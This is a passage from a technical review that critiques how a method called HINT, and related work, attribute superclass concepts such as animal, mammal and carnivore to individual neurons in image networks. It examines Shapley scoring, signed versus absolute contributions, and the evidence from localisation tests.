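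Wang and colleagues claim in their supplement that their score has the efficiency property. The linear score $2a - b$, for two neurons $a$ and $b$, is a counterexample. Let $a = b = 1$, with 0 as the baseline for both. Adding $a$ raises the score by 2 whether or not $b$ is present, and adding $b$ always lowers it by 1. The signed contributions, 2 and −1, sum to 1, which is the difference between the score and its baseline, but the absolute contributions sum to 3. The two sums agree only when no neuron's contribution is negative.

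The equation they give for efficiency has a further problem. Its right-hand side is the average over all vectors of $L_e(r) - E(L_e(r))$, the confidence minus its expected value. If the expectation is taken over the same vectors, this average is zero by definition. The left-hand side is a sum of scores that can't be negative, so the equation could hold only if every neuron scored zero. Additivity, another of the four properties they list, also fails, because a neuron that contributes 0.2 to one classifier and −0.2 to another contributes nothing to their sum.

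It makes sense to take absolute values somewhere, because an ideal *mammal* neuron raises the confidence on mammals and lowers it on everything else, so its signed contributions could average to nearly zero over all vectors. The absolute value is a reasonable measure of how much a neuron matters, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron detects the concept. A neuron for car wheels can rank high for *mammal* just because its activation makes the classifier confident that a wheel isn't a mammal. For example, Wang and colleagues list neuron 199 as contributing to both *bird* and *car*, although their supplement describes it as active on birds' heads and deactivated on car wheels.

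This problem is easy to fix. With a linear classifier, one can print the sign of the weight next to each score, or average the signed contributions separately over the concept's vectors and over the negatives. Dixit and colleagues keep the signs in their digit networks, which is how they found neurons that helped with some digits and hurt with others.

The published scores may not follow the published formula. In a 768-neuron layer of Inception v3, a convolutional network, Wang and colleagues report that 711 neurons have scores above zero for *animal*, 615 for *person* and 387 for *plant*. They take the low count for *plant* as a sign that fewer neurons are responsible for it. By their formula, the other 381 neurons would need scores of exactly zero, meaning they never change the classifier's confidence. That would be odd for a classifier trained without a penalty that sets weights to zero.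 If the scores could be negative, it would be unremarkable for about half of them to fall below zero.

### Twenty neurons on PASCAL VOC 2007

Wang and colleagues tested the ranking by choosing 20 of the 512 neurons in features.30 in three ways: by Shapley value, by absolute weight and at random. They trained classifiers for *whole*, *person*, *animal* and *bird* on the chosen neurons, then ran the classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. The positions where a classifier detected its concept formed a mask, which they compared with the true outline.

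They report that the Shapley choice did better than both alternatives. They show the result only in a bar chart without printed values, so the exact size of the advantage isn't given. The axes end at 70% for the share of the object that the mask covers, which Wang and colleagues call the "pointing game", and at 12% for intersection over union, the overlap score that Network Dissection also uses.

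An intersection over union of at most 12% is low. If a mask covered 70% of the object in a photograph and the ratio was 12%, the mask would be about five and a half times as large as the object. Coverage alone favours large masks, and a classifier that marked the whole picture would score 100%. In the same supplement, for example, a network called DenseNet161 reached 94.1% coverage of the lesions on chest X-rays while highlighting practically everything.

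The comparison shows that the choice of neurons matters and that Shapley scores are more useful than raw weights for this task. The advantage may not come from collaboration between neurons, though, because with a fixed classifier the Shapley score is roughly the neuron's weight times the spread of its activations. The comparison leaves out that product, which takes seconds to compute. If the product worked as well as the Shapley score, the sampling would be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues' larger localisation test, which uses 10% to 80% of the neurons, compares Shapley values only with random choice.

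### Counting filters with Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, had already asked how many neurons a concept needs. They mainly studied AlexNet, using the annotated images from Network Dissection, which cover 1,197 concepts. For each concept they trained a linear classifier on all neurons of a layer, kept the $F$ neurons with the largest absolute weights, and trained new weights for those alone. Repeating this for different $F$ shows where extra neurons stop helping.

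The number of neurons needed depended on the task. Deciding whether a concept was present anywhere in the picture took about 50 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer for most categories, and about 15 for scenes. When the task was to mark the concept's position, performance levelled off at 8 neurons for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Adding more neurons after that made the result slightly worse for materials and parts. Combinations of neurons beat the best single neuron on average in every category, for some colours by a factor of four.

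*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) later used the figure for objects, with a 16-neuron-per-concept version of Net2Vec as one of its baselines. HINT uses a similar number, 20, but 16 is an average over many objects in one layer of one network, and a broad superclass may well need more.

Fong and Vedaldi select neurons by weight, which has weaknesses that retraining after the selection only partly fixes. The new weights no longer depend on the discarded neurons, but retraining can't bring back a useful neuron that was discarded because a near copy had received much of the weight. Their counts are therefore better read as upper limits, since 16 neurons chosen this way are enough but a better selection might need fewer.

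### Sparse probing

Sparse probing uses a classifier that can draw on only a limited number of neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, allow at most $k$ nonzero weights and look for the best $k$ neurons. Trying every combination is infeasible, as there are about $3 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose ten neurons from 512.

Gurnee and colleagues describe several shortcuts. One can rank neurons by the difference between their mean activations with and without the concept, or by how much information each shares with the label. One can also train with an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, and keep the neurons with the largest weights. Another method starts with many neurons and repeatedly retrains on a smaller set of those with the largest weights. For small $k$, they first filter out most neurons by mean difference, then use an optimisation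 algorithm that can prove that no other choice from the remaining neurons fits the training data better. In every case they retrain a classifier on the final $k$ neurons.

An L1 penalty solves only part of the correlation problem. For the identical fur neurons, it rules out the weights $(5, -3)$, whose absolute values sum to 8. But the penalty is the same for $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which both sum to 2, so one of the two neurons may drop off the list by chance.

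The tests used seven language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and covered more than 100 features of text, such as whether a passage is French or Python code. In early layers, many features needed combinations of neurons, each of which responded to several unrelated things. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single general feature. The tests don't show whether image networks have the same pattern for superclasses.

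One of their diagnostics, comparing precision with recall, suits a taxonomy well. If the chosen neurons give high precision and low recall, they may represent something more specific than the concept. Low precision with high recall suggests something more general, or neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that responds to all dogs and nothing else has perfect precision for *carnivore* but a recall of 75%. A neuron that responds to all mammals has perfect recall for *carnivore* but a precision of 72%. Their F1 scores are nearly equal, at 0.86 and 0.84, and Wang and colleagues report only F1 for their concept classifiers.

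### One labelled neuron per concept

Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, use only one neuron per concept and train no classifier. They studied a network trained on about 200 hours of head-camera video from one child, paired with transcripts of what adults said to the child. Their method, NeuronClassifier, first labels every neuron with one of 30,427 words. It uses CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, to score how similar each word is to each picture in a collection, then gives each neuron the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations on those pictures. For a concept such as "rug", the method takes the best-matching neuron with that label. Given four pictures, it chooses the one that activates this neuron most.

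The tests used photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The child-trained network was right in 77.8% of trials. It scored 79.5% on objects whose names occurred in the transcripts, where the original method of comparing the picture with the word scored 36.2%. It scored 76.8% on objects whose names never occurred. A network trained on ImageNet scored 91.9%.

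These figures cover only the objects for which the labelling found a neuron, which were slightly under half of the 200 classes for the child-trained network. The same network with random weights still had neurons labelled for about 28% of the classes, so many labels must be accidental. The pictures used for labelling also came from the same collection as the test pictures, which favours the chosen neurons. Picking a rug out of four random objects is much easier than detecting rugs in general. The fair test for *mammal* would be to pick out a mammal among birds and lizards, which Ke and colleagues don't attempt.

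### Selectivity in ConceptTracer

A neuron can be informative about *mammal* and equally informative about twenty other concepts. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, separate the two questions. The saliency of neuron $i$ for concept $j$ is their normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the activation reveals nothing about whether the concept is present and 1 if it determines it completely. The selectivity is the concept's share of the neuron's total:

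$$\text{selectivity}(i,j) = \frac{\text{saliency}(i,j)}{\sum_{c} \text{saliency}(i,c)}.$$

They then shuffle the concept labels many times and keep only the neuron-concept pairs whose values are higher than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of pairs.

Knauer and colleagues tested this on TabPFN, a network for tables of data rather than images, using records of emergency patients. The concepts formed a hierarchy of diagnoses, from "signs and symptoms" through "shock" to "cardiogenic shock". Less than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for a concept. Sparse probes, including some that rank neurons by Shapley values, missed the most selective neuron-concept pairs. That isn't surprising, because a sparse probe selects neurons that together predict the concept well, even if they also serve other concepts.

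Selectivity would need careful interpretation in a taxonomy of animals, because the concepts overlap. Every carnivore is a mammal, so a good *mammal* neuron will also be informative about *carnivore* and *vertebrate*, which lowers its selectivity for *mammal*. Selectivity also depends on the number of concepts. Knauer and colleagues had 24 general diagnoses and several hundred more specific ones, and the general ones formed a separate cluster with higher selectivity. A fair comparison would be between concepts at the same level.

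Like HINT's score, mutual information ignores sign, so a neuron that is silent on mammals and active on other images counts as a *mammal* neuron. It also scores neurons one at a time, so identical fur neurons each get full credit and the contrast neuron gets none.

### Testing groups of correlated neurons

Ranking neurons always produces a top twenty, even if none of them is related to the concept. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (October 2026) replaces the ranking with statistical tests. Its procedure, CUTTIE, controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of making even one false selection.

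CUTTIE first arranges the neurons of a layer in a tree, so that strongly correlated neurons share a branch. It then uses separate data to test the branches from the top down. At each branch, it tests whether the neurons carry information about the target that the rest of the layer lacks, and it moves on to the smaller branches only if they do. The significance threshold becomes stricter as the branches shrink. With an error rate of 5% and 512 neurons, the threshold is 0.05 for the whole layer and about 0.0001 for a single neuron.

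CUTTIE handles the fur neurons better than any of the rankings. Neither neuron adds information to the other, so testing each one separately finds nothing. But the branch containing both carries information that no other neuron has, so CUTTIE reports the pair. If the data are not enough to choose between two neurons, the result shows this.

In simulations with 32 neurons and known answers, CUTTIE kept its error rate close to the intended 5%. When two neurons detected patterns with a correlation of 0.9, it found almost every such pair even in the smallest samples, while testing neurons one by one needed at least 2,000 examples. A ranking by average activation included a wrong neuron nearly every time, but it doesn't use the target, so it is a much weaker baseline than HINT's score would have been.

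The real application of CUTTIE was to a convolutional network that predicts from a DNA sequence how accessible the DNA is in different cell types of zebrafish embryos. CUTTIE selected 112 of the network's 352 neurons, and many of them matched known binding patterns of regulatory proteins. Nobody has yet reported such a test for image superclasses in this line of work, but the procedure allows any kind of input, and the target could be the label *mammal*. The tests require independent examples, and the 196 activation vectors of one photograph aren't independent, so one would have to reduce each neuron's activations to a single value per photograph, such as the maximum over all positions, as the DNA study does.

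## Which neurons serve animal, mammal and carnivore

Wang and colleagues mapped each concept to its ten highest-scoring neurons in features.30 of VGG-19. Neuron 445 scores highest of all 512 for *animal*, *vertebrate*, *mammal* and *carnivore*, and it also contributes to *canine* and *bird*. Neuron 199 contributes to *mammal*, *bird* and *car*, and neurons 322 and 347 contribute to *reptile* and *bird*.

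Two lists of ten neurons drawn at random from 512 would share 0.2 neurons on average, and two or more in only about 1.4% of cases, so chance is a poor explanation of the overlap. Wang and colleagues attribute it to physical similarities between mammals, reptiles and birds, and they think neuron 445 captures both general features of animals and features of particular species. They may be right, but HINT's scores would be much the same if other explanations were true.

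### Bird heads and car wheels

Wang and colleagues conclude that neuron 199 can detect both birds and cars, because it is active on bird heads and suppressed on car wheels. It is the odd case because birds and cars have no anatomy in common.

Because HINT's score ignores signs, a neuron activated only by bird heads could appear on both lists. Suppose its value is 3 on a bird's head, −3 on a wheel and 0 on average. With a weight of 0.5, the *bird* classifier adds 1.5 to its sum at the head and subtracts 1.5 at the wheel. With a weight of −0.5, the *car* classifier does the reverse. The neuron therefore gets the same high score for both concepts.

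The network itself may be unable to use this evidence for cars. Values from features.30 can be negative, but the next step in VGG-19 sets every negative value to zero. A value of −3 for a wheel and −0.1 for a patch of lawn therefore both reach later layers as zero. If HINT's classifiers work on the values before that step, their results for neuron 199 reflect information about cars that the network discards.

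Wang and colleagues also found that the *bird* classifier responds to the wheels of a car, and they attribute this to the neurons that *bird* and *car* share. Neuron 199 is unlikely to be the cause. If its weight for *bird* is positive, its low value on a wheel makes the classifier less confident there. A negative weight is unlikely, because a bird's head would then lower the classifier's confidence. Another neuron probably causes the false detection, perhaps one that responds to dark discs such as eyes and tyres.

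Neuron 445 may likewise be on the list for *bird* only because it lowers the classifier's confidence on mammals.

### How many neurons serve *animal*

In one layer of Inception v3, 711 neurons (93%) score above zero for *animal*, 615 (80%) for *person* and 387 (50%) for *plant*. Wang and colleagues suggest that *plant* has the fewest because ImageNet contains few plant classes. But ImageNet has only three classes of people (ballplayer, groom and scuba diver) and, under WordNet's categories, only two of plants (daisy and yellow lady's slipper). If the number of classes determined the number of neurons, *person* should have about as many as *plant*, but its count is much closer to that of *animal*.

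Such counts are weak evidence in any case, because absolute values turn even random errors into positive scores. Suppose a neuron has no effect at all on the classifier, but each sampled change in confidence contains a random error with standard deviation $s$. After $M$ samples, the absolute value of the average is expected to be

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi M}},$$

which is 0.008 for $s = 0.1$ and $M = 100$. By this reasoning all 768 neurons should score above zero for every concept. A more meaningful count would come from repeating the calculation with shuffled concept labels, then counting the neurons whose real scores clearly exceed their shuffled ones.

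A localisation test gives better evidence of how widely *animal* is spread across neurons. Wang and colleagues trained *animal* classifiers on some of a layer's neurons and used them to draw boxes around birds in CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box exceeds 50%.

| Network | Neurons used (10% of the layer) | Highest Shapley scores | Random choice |
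|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 51 | 66.6% | 56.2% |
| Inception v3 | 77 | 49.0% | 14.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 102 | 60.2% | 4.7% |

Wang and colleagues infer that few neurons in VGG-16 are responsible for *animal*, since adding more hardly improves the result. The last column points the other way. If only a few neurons carried the concept, a random tenth of the layer would miss most of them, yet in VGG-16 it does nearly as well as the best tenth. The information seems to be spread over much of the layer, with many neurons able to stand in for each other. VGG-19 has a very similar design, so its top ten for *animal* are probably ten out of many that could do the job. (The test uses only birds, and a classifier that finds the main object in the picture, whatever it is, would also do well.)

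### What neuron 445 may respond to

Neuron 445 may respond to something most animals have, such as eyes. If so, its rank at four levels would reflect a real general feature.

It may also rank first four times because the four classifiers were trained on largely the same photographs. Carnivores make up 72% of the mammal classes, mammals 65% of the vertebrates, and vertebrates 85% of the animals. HINT also uses the same responsible region of a husky photograph at every level, so all four classifiers train on the same activation vectors from it. Any neuron that responds to dogs or fur will therefore help all four.

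Or the neuron may respond to several unrelated things, some of which aren't animals. Wang and colleagues show its activation maps only for pictures of animals, mammals and canines, so these maps couldn't reveal a response to carpets.

The leaf-class counts allow a rough comparison. If a concept with share $p$ of the leaf classes lies inside a concept with share $q$, the correlation between their labels is

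$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}.$$

The table applies this to three imaginary neurons, one that responds perfectly to dogs, one to mammals and one to all animals. It assumes the same number of photographs for each class and ignores background positions.

| Concept | Dog neuron | Mammal neuron | Animal neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| canine | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| carnivore | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| mammal | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
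| vertebrate | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| animal | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The mammal neuron has a correlation of at least 0.65 with all five concepts, while each of the other two has a correlation below 0.5 with at least one. A neuron for furry mammals could therefore rank first for four concepts and also contribute to *canine*, as neuron 445 does, even if the network had no neuron for animals in general. A dog neuron fits this pattern less well, because it should stand out most for *canine*. This evidence is only suggestive, since a neuron's rank also depends on the other neurons in the layer. If none of them responds to all animals, a dog neuron could still rank first for *animal*.

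A better test would train the four classifiers on separate photographs: *carnivore* on the 40 carnivore classes that aren't dogs, *mammal* on the 60 mammals that aren't carnivores, *vertebrate* on the 119 vertebrates that aren't mammals, and *animal* on the 61 invertebrates, each against manufactured objects and background. If neuron 445 responds to a general animal feature, it should contribute strongly and positively to all four. If the shared photographs caused the overlap, it should drop out of some of the lists, most likely the one for invertebrates.

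Averaging the neuron's activation over new photographs of each of the 1,000 leaf classes could show whether it mixes unrelated features. High averages for both terriers and doormats would indicate a mixture. Wang and colleagues do not report this test.

### Labels from two million classes

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) start with a neuron, rather than with a concept as HINT does, and look for the neuron's concept in a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They trained a convolutional network on ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways, and studied the 64 neurons of a layer near its output.

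For each neuron, they used images that raised its activation to at least 80% of its maximum as positive examples and images that left it at 20% or less as negative examples. Each image came with a list of its objects, which they linked to the hierarchy. A logic program then searched for the class description that best separated the two sets, a procedure called concept induction.

The negative examples affect how general the label is. If a neuron fires on dogs, cats and bears, and all the negatives are birds, then *carnivore* and *mammal* separate the sets equally well. Adding one horse to the negatives would make *carnivore* the better label, because a horse is a mammal but not a carnivore.

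Dalal and colleagues tested each label on new pictures from Google Images and accepted it if at least 80% of them activated the neuron. Neuron 1, labelled "cross walk", was active on 88.7% of 186 crosswalk pictures and on 28.9% of the pictures for other labels. Twenty of the 64 neurons passed, with 19 different labels. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match neurons with 20,000 common English words, produced only 5 different labels that passed. So a large hierarchy can supply useful names, but more than two thirds of the neurons had no confirmed label.

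A neuron can pass the test and still be a poor detector, because the test doesn't measure how often other pictures activate it. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) found that the neuron for "central reservation", the strip between the lanes of a highway, was active on 95.5% of the pictures that show one and on 85.0% of those that don't. When they counted only activations above 40% of the maximum, the second figure fell to 19.7%.

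They treat such a percentage as the chance that a detection is wrong. For "buffet", 12.4% of other pictures push the neuron above 20% of its maximum, so they conclude that at most about 12.4% of its detections are false. This confuses the share of other pictures that activate the neuron with the share of its detections that are false. If 1% of all pictures show a buffet and the neuron detects 83.6% of them (its rate at the most lenient threshold), about 94% of its detections are false, because far more pictures have no buffet. On a second collection of photographs, the 12.4% rose to 25.8%.

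The same calculation gives higher precision for more general concepts. A neuron with these two rates would have a precision of 56% if its concept were as common among ImageNet's classes as *carnivore*, and 82% if it were as common as *animal*. A neuron can therefore look like a better detector of *animal* than of *carnivore* only because more of the classes are animals.

### Single neurons, combinations and clusters

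Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, label neurons with WordNet concepts, as HINT does, but they use pictures with outlined objects. To get a mask for *animal*, they merge the masks of everything below it in WordNet. This raised the number of usable concepts from 672 to 1,177 without new annotation. Merging also brings back the problem of shared photographs, because in a picture that contains only a dog and a cat, the masks for *animal* and *carnivore* are identical.

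For single neurons in networks trained to recognise scenes, they compared intersection over union with recall, the fraction of a concept's area on which the neuron is active. The top three concepts for neuron 196 in a late layer of ResNet-18 were, in order, *house*, *shelter* and *building* by intersection over union, and *bandstand*, *pavilion* and *shed* by recall.

The scores disagree because each neuron counts as active at only 0.5% of all positions. Recall favours specific concepts, since a concept that covers 5% of the positions can reach a recall of at most 10%, while a rare one can reach 100%. Intersection over union falls when the neuron is active outside the concept, so a narrow concept such as *bandstand* scores lower if the neuron also responds to other buildings. The choice of score can likewise affect whether a neuron is matched to *carnivore* or to *animal*.

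Massidda and Bacciu also trained linear combinations of neurons for each concept, which matched the concepts better than single neurons did. They then clustered neurons or combinations from successive layers whose concepts are similar according to WordNet. One cluster in ResNet-18 consists of 16 combinations for six animal concepts. Within this cluster, they measured how often a small push towards one concept in an earlier layer raises another concept in a later layer. A push towards *vertebrate* raised *animal* at 86% of the positions that show an animal. For clusters of randomly chosen concepts, the average was about 50%, the level expected by chance.

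The clusters are bound to look meaningful, since WordNet determines which concepts are joined. The influence between layers is better evidence, though it may also arise because the combinations learned from nearly the same pixels. An ablation test in AlexNet gives some further support. Switching off a cluster of 27 neurons for clothing lowered the accuracy for clothing stores by 8 percentage points, compared with 5 points for switching off only the neurons labelled *jersey*. The *jersey* neurons are only part of the cluster, so some of the difference may come from switching off more neurons. Switching off random sets of 27 neurons would have been a fairer comparison.

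### More training, fewer shared neurons

The overlap that HINT found may also depend on how well the network was trained. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe each neuron by the picture details that activate it most, usually 30. They use a CLIP-type model to turn each detail into a vector, then average the vectors to represent the neuron, which lets them compare it with words or other neurons.

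One comparison used two versions of ResNet-50, one trained longer and better on ImageNet than the other. The less trained version has a neuron for mop-like textures that helps it recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white corded coat. The two classes share this neuron because they look alike, although they are far apart in WordNet. The better trained version has a neuron specifically for the Komondor. It also has more neurons labelled as animals and fewer labelled as parts of animals.

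In that result, longer training seems to have moved neurons towards the leaf classes and away from features that many animals share, rather than producing general *animal* neurons. The "animal" group contains labels for particular species and breeds, and Dreyer and colleagues describe the better-trained network's concepts as more specific, such as the fur textures of particular dogs. Over a hundred of its neurons have labels related to dogs.

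They also report that several neurons in VGG-16 have more than one role. This makes a mixture of unrelated features somewhat more plausible for neuron 445, whose network is from the same family. To check for such a mixture, their method splits a neuron's strongest picture details into two clusters and computes 1 minus the cosine similarity between the clusters' summed vectors. The result is near 0 if both clusters show the same kind of thing, and higher if they differ.

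Judging a neuron by its strongest activations can make it look more specialised than it is. A neuron that responds to all mammals, but slightly more to dogs, could have only dogs in its top 30 details and be labelled "dog". HINT's classifiers also use weaker activations, so the two methods can give different results for the same neuron without either being wrong.

### Groups of neurons

If single neurons are unreliable detectors, several that must fire together may do better. Dalal and colleagues tried this with four neurons related to skyscrapers, counting any activation above zero:

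| Neurons that must all be active | Skyscraper pictures | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

Together, the first three neurons cut false activations by almost half but lower recall by 4 percentage points. Adding the fourth cuts the remaining false activations by more than half, but the classifier then misses many more skyscrapers.

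*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of neurons as its basic unit. The method starts from the output for one leaf class and works backwards through the network. For each target neuron, it takes the 50 picture details that activate the neuron most and looks for up to 16 neurons in the previous layer whose removal would change that set the most. Trying all combinations would take too long, so it ranks the candidates by integrated gradients. It then groups neurons that respond to similar details. A neuron with several roles can belong to several groups, so it doesn't have to be given a single label.

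Cao and colleagues measure how strongly a picture shows a group's feature by dividing each neuron's activation by its maximum and taking the geometric mean. Three neurons at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01 have an ordinary mean of 0.54 but a geometric mean of only 0.19, so one nearly inactive neuron can give the group a low score.

In tests on 50 ImageNet classes, switching off the selected neurons in one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. In ResNet-50, pictures wrongly classified as bees scored high for groups of neurons that respond to pink petals and green backgrounds, and switching off those groups changed the predictions. These results go further than HINT's evidence for neuron 445 because they show that the network's output depends on the neurons. However, random neurons are a weak comparison, since most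 neurons matter little for any single class.

NeurFlow can't start from *mammal*, because the network has no such output. One could instead build the groups for each of the 218 mammal classes and check which groups recur. The 118 dog breeds would have to count as a single class, or the most common groups would probably be for dogs.

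## How the image regions change with the concept level

A concept classifier has no weights for location, so the *mammal* classifier can score all 196 positions of features.30 in a new photograph. Stretching the resulting 14 by 14 grid of scores to the size of the photograph gives a heatmap. The positions that score above a cut-off form a mask, and a box around the mask gives an estimate of where the mammal is.

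HINT's classifiers have no constant term, so the confidence exceeds 0.5 exactly when the weighted sum $\alpha^\top r$ is positive. With a cut-off of 0.5, doubling all the activations at a position doesn't change whether it is in the mask, because only the proportions between neurons matter. The mask's outline is always rough, and it can extend onto the lawn around a dog because the vectors there may contain information about the dog.

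Wang and colleagues report that the masks grow as concepts become more general. Their *whole* classifier tends to cover the entire object, while classifiers for specific concepts concentrate on distinctive parts such as eyes and heads. Covering the entire object would be useful because methods that learn to locate objects from image labels alone often find only the most distinctive part.

### Three ways to score a mask

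Localisation accuracy is the share of photographs in which the predicted box and the true box have an intersection over union above 50%. The other two measures compare the mask $M$ directly with the object's area $G$:

$$\text{pointing game} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{intersection over union} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|}.$$

The name "pointing game" usually refers to a different test, which asks whether the strongest single point of a heatmap lands on the object.

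The three measures can disagree badly. Suppose the object fills a square of 6 by 6 positions in the 14 by 14 grid:

| Mask | Pointing game | Intersection over union | Box counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 positions on the head | 17% | 17% | no |
| 2 opposite corners of the object | 6% | 6% | yes |
| 10 by 10 square around the object | 100% | 36% | no |
| whole picture | 100% | 18% | no |

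Localisation accuracy depends only on the mask's outer edges, so a mask with just two well-placed positions can score well. Intersection over union penalises masks that are too large, but a useless mask can still score highest if the others score poorly. In the chest X-ray test by Wang and colleagues, DenseNet161's masks covered practically everything, yet it had the highest intersection over union of seven networks, at 18.2%. None of the others exceeded 4.6%.

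### Why general concepts might have larger masks

Wang and colleagues attribute the larger masks to pooling, because the positives for *whole* contain the features of all its members. But a husky photograph contributes the same responsible region at every level, so the *whole* classifier is trained on no more of the husky than the *canine* classifier is. Any effect of pooling on the husky's mask must therefore come from other species. Suppose the network recognises huskies by the face and flamingos by the legs. The positives for *animal* then include both faces and legs. If the neurons for flamingo legs also respond to dog legs, the classifier will mark the husky's legs, although no husky photograph supplied legs as positives.

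The negative examples could produce the same effect. Those for *whole* are mostly background, so anything that distinguishes an object from lawn or sky counts as evidence. The *bird* classifier must also reject dogs and lizards, and legs don't help much with that, so its mask should shrink towards beaks and feathers. Specific classifiers also pick out eyes. Most animals have eyes, but a vector centred on one also covers much of the surrounding face, which differs a great deal between species.

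Training a second *bird* classifier on the same positives, but with only background as negatives, could separate the two explanations. If its masks grew to the size of those for *whole*, the original negatives would be the cause, but if they stayed on the heads, pooling would be the better explanation.

Nobody seems to have run this test, but work on saliency maps shows that the comparison class affects which parts of an image are highlighted. Class activation mapping (CAM) makes a heatmap by adding up a layer's channels, weighted by their importance for a class. *Finer-CAM* (2025) extends this method by contrasting the class with similar classes, so the heatmap for the same network and photograph highlights the details in which the classes differ.

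Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, treat "Why husky?", "Why dog?" and "Why husky and not other dogs?" as separate questions that need separate maps. For a photograph of a sports car, they show that the map from ResNet-50 changes when the question becomes "and not a convertible" or "and not other cars". They scored ten saliency methods on four networks, two of them vision transformers, by blacking out the highest-rated pixels in steps of 10% and measuring the change in the output probabilities. For the larger transformer on ImageNet, the best method scored 39.2 on questions about a whole WordNet group and 4.5 on questions that contrast a class with the rest of its group.

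They conclude that it is easier to produce faithful maps for groups than for distinctions within them. The scores are poor evidence for this because the formulas for groups and for distinctions measure different things. If the published scores are percentages, the printed formula for whole groups also can't produce them. It averages the fall in probability over a group's classes. Each group has at least five classes, and their probabilities sum to at most 1, so the average can't exceed 20%, but some published scores are above 46.

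#### A check on the size of the boxes

In *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022), Cole, Wilber and colleagues tested the common belief that more specific labels lead to smaller boxes. They assembled 138,000 photographs of 500 animal species for training, and 25,000 more with carefully checked boxes. They trained networks on labels at each level from species up to phylum and used CAM to draw boxes.

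At the species level the boxes were typically larger than the animals, and they shrank towards the true size as the labels became more general, which is the opposite of what the belief predicts. Localisation improved by up to 5.1 points and then dropped at the phylum level, where the heatmaps broke into many pieces. The network could still classify the photographs very well at that level, and Cole and colleagues suggest that with such broad labels it relies on the scene as a whole, such as land or water.

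This doesn't refute HINT, because Cole and colleagues changed the training labels, while HINT analyses a network trained on leaf classes. In a test closer to HINT, they trained on species and averaged the heatmaps of all species in the same genus, family or larger group. These averaged maps located the animals less well than the ordinary map at every level. Earlier work that they cite found that averaged maps cover more of the object, which is consistent with HINT, but improve localisation only on a set of bird photographs, not on ImageNet. So a general concept may well give a larger mask, but that mask is often a worse guide to where the object ends.

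### Finding birds with an *animal* classifier

Wang and colleagues repeated their bird localisation test on CUB-200-2011 with larger shares of each layer's neurons, again chosen by Shapley score or at random. The table gives the localisation accuracy:

| Neurons used | VGG-16, ranked | VGG-16, random | ResNet-50, ranked | ResNet-50, random | Inception v3, ranked | Inception v3, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
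| 10% | 66.6% | 56.2% | 60.2% | 4.7% | 49.0% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 65.2% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 35.9% | 55.8% | 34.2% |
| 40% | 61.3% | 60.5% | 77.3% | 68.6% | 52.8% | 48.1% |
| 80% | 64.8% | 61.5% | 80.2% | 76.5% | 56.2% | 53.0% |

In ResNet-50, accuracy keeps rising as the classifier gets more neurons. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the layer contributes to *animal*, and the columns for randomly chosen neurons support this. A random 40% of the neurons does slightly better than the best 20%, so doubling the number of neurons makes up for choosing them at random. But the contributions must be very unequal, because a random 10% does much worse than the best 10%.

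Adding neurons hardly helps VGG-16, as one would expect if many of them carry much the same information. Accuracy even falls from 66.6% to 61.3% as the ranked set grows, although the larger set includes the smaller one and the classifier could give the added neurons zero weight. This can happen because the classifier is trained to separate responsible regions from the negatives, and the classifier that does this best may not produce the best boxes.

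The gap between ranked and random neurons narrows in all three networks as the sets grow, largely because the two sets share more of their neurons. A tenth of the ResNet-50 layer is 102 neurons, and a random set of that size contains about 10 of the top 102. At 80%, each set has 819 of the 1,024 neurons, so any two sets must share at least 614. The 80% row can therefore show how much information the layer holds but is almost useless as a test of the ranking.

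The 4.7% for ResNet-50 is suspiciously low. Cole and colleagues report a baseline that places the same blob in the centre of every photograph, without using a network. It scored 56.8 on CUB-200-2011, against 63.0 for CAM. Their score averages over several overlap thresholds and uses the best cut-off for each method, so it isn't directly comparable with the table, but it does show that guessing the middle works fairly well on bird photographs. The random sets in VGG-16 may be doing little more than guessing the middle. A classifier that does far worse than a centred blob probably has masks that are nearly empty or much too large. Some of the gap in ResNet-50 may therefore come from a bad cut-off rather than missing information, and choosing the best cut-off for each classifier would show how much.

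Differences between the networks could also come from the choice of layers. The VGG-16 layer is the 12th of 13 convolutional layers and the ResNet-50 layer is the last in the 13th of 16 blocks, but the Inception v3 layer is about halfway through the network.

#### Comparison with specialised methods

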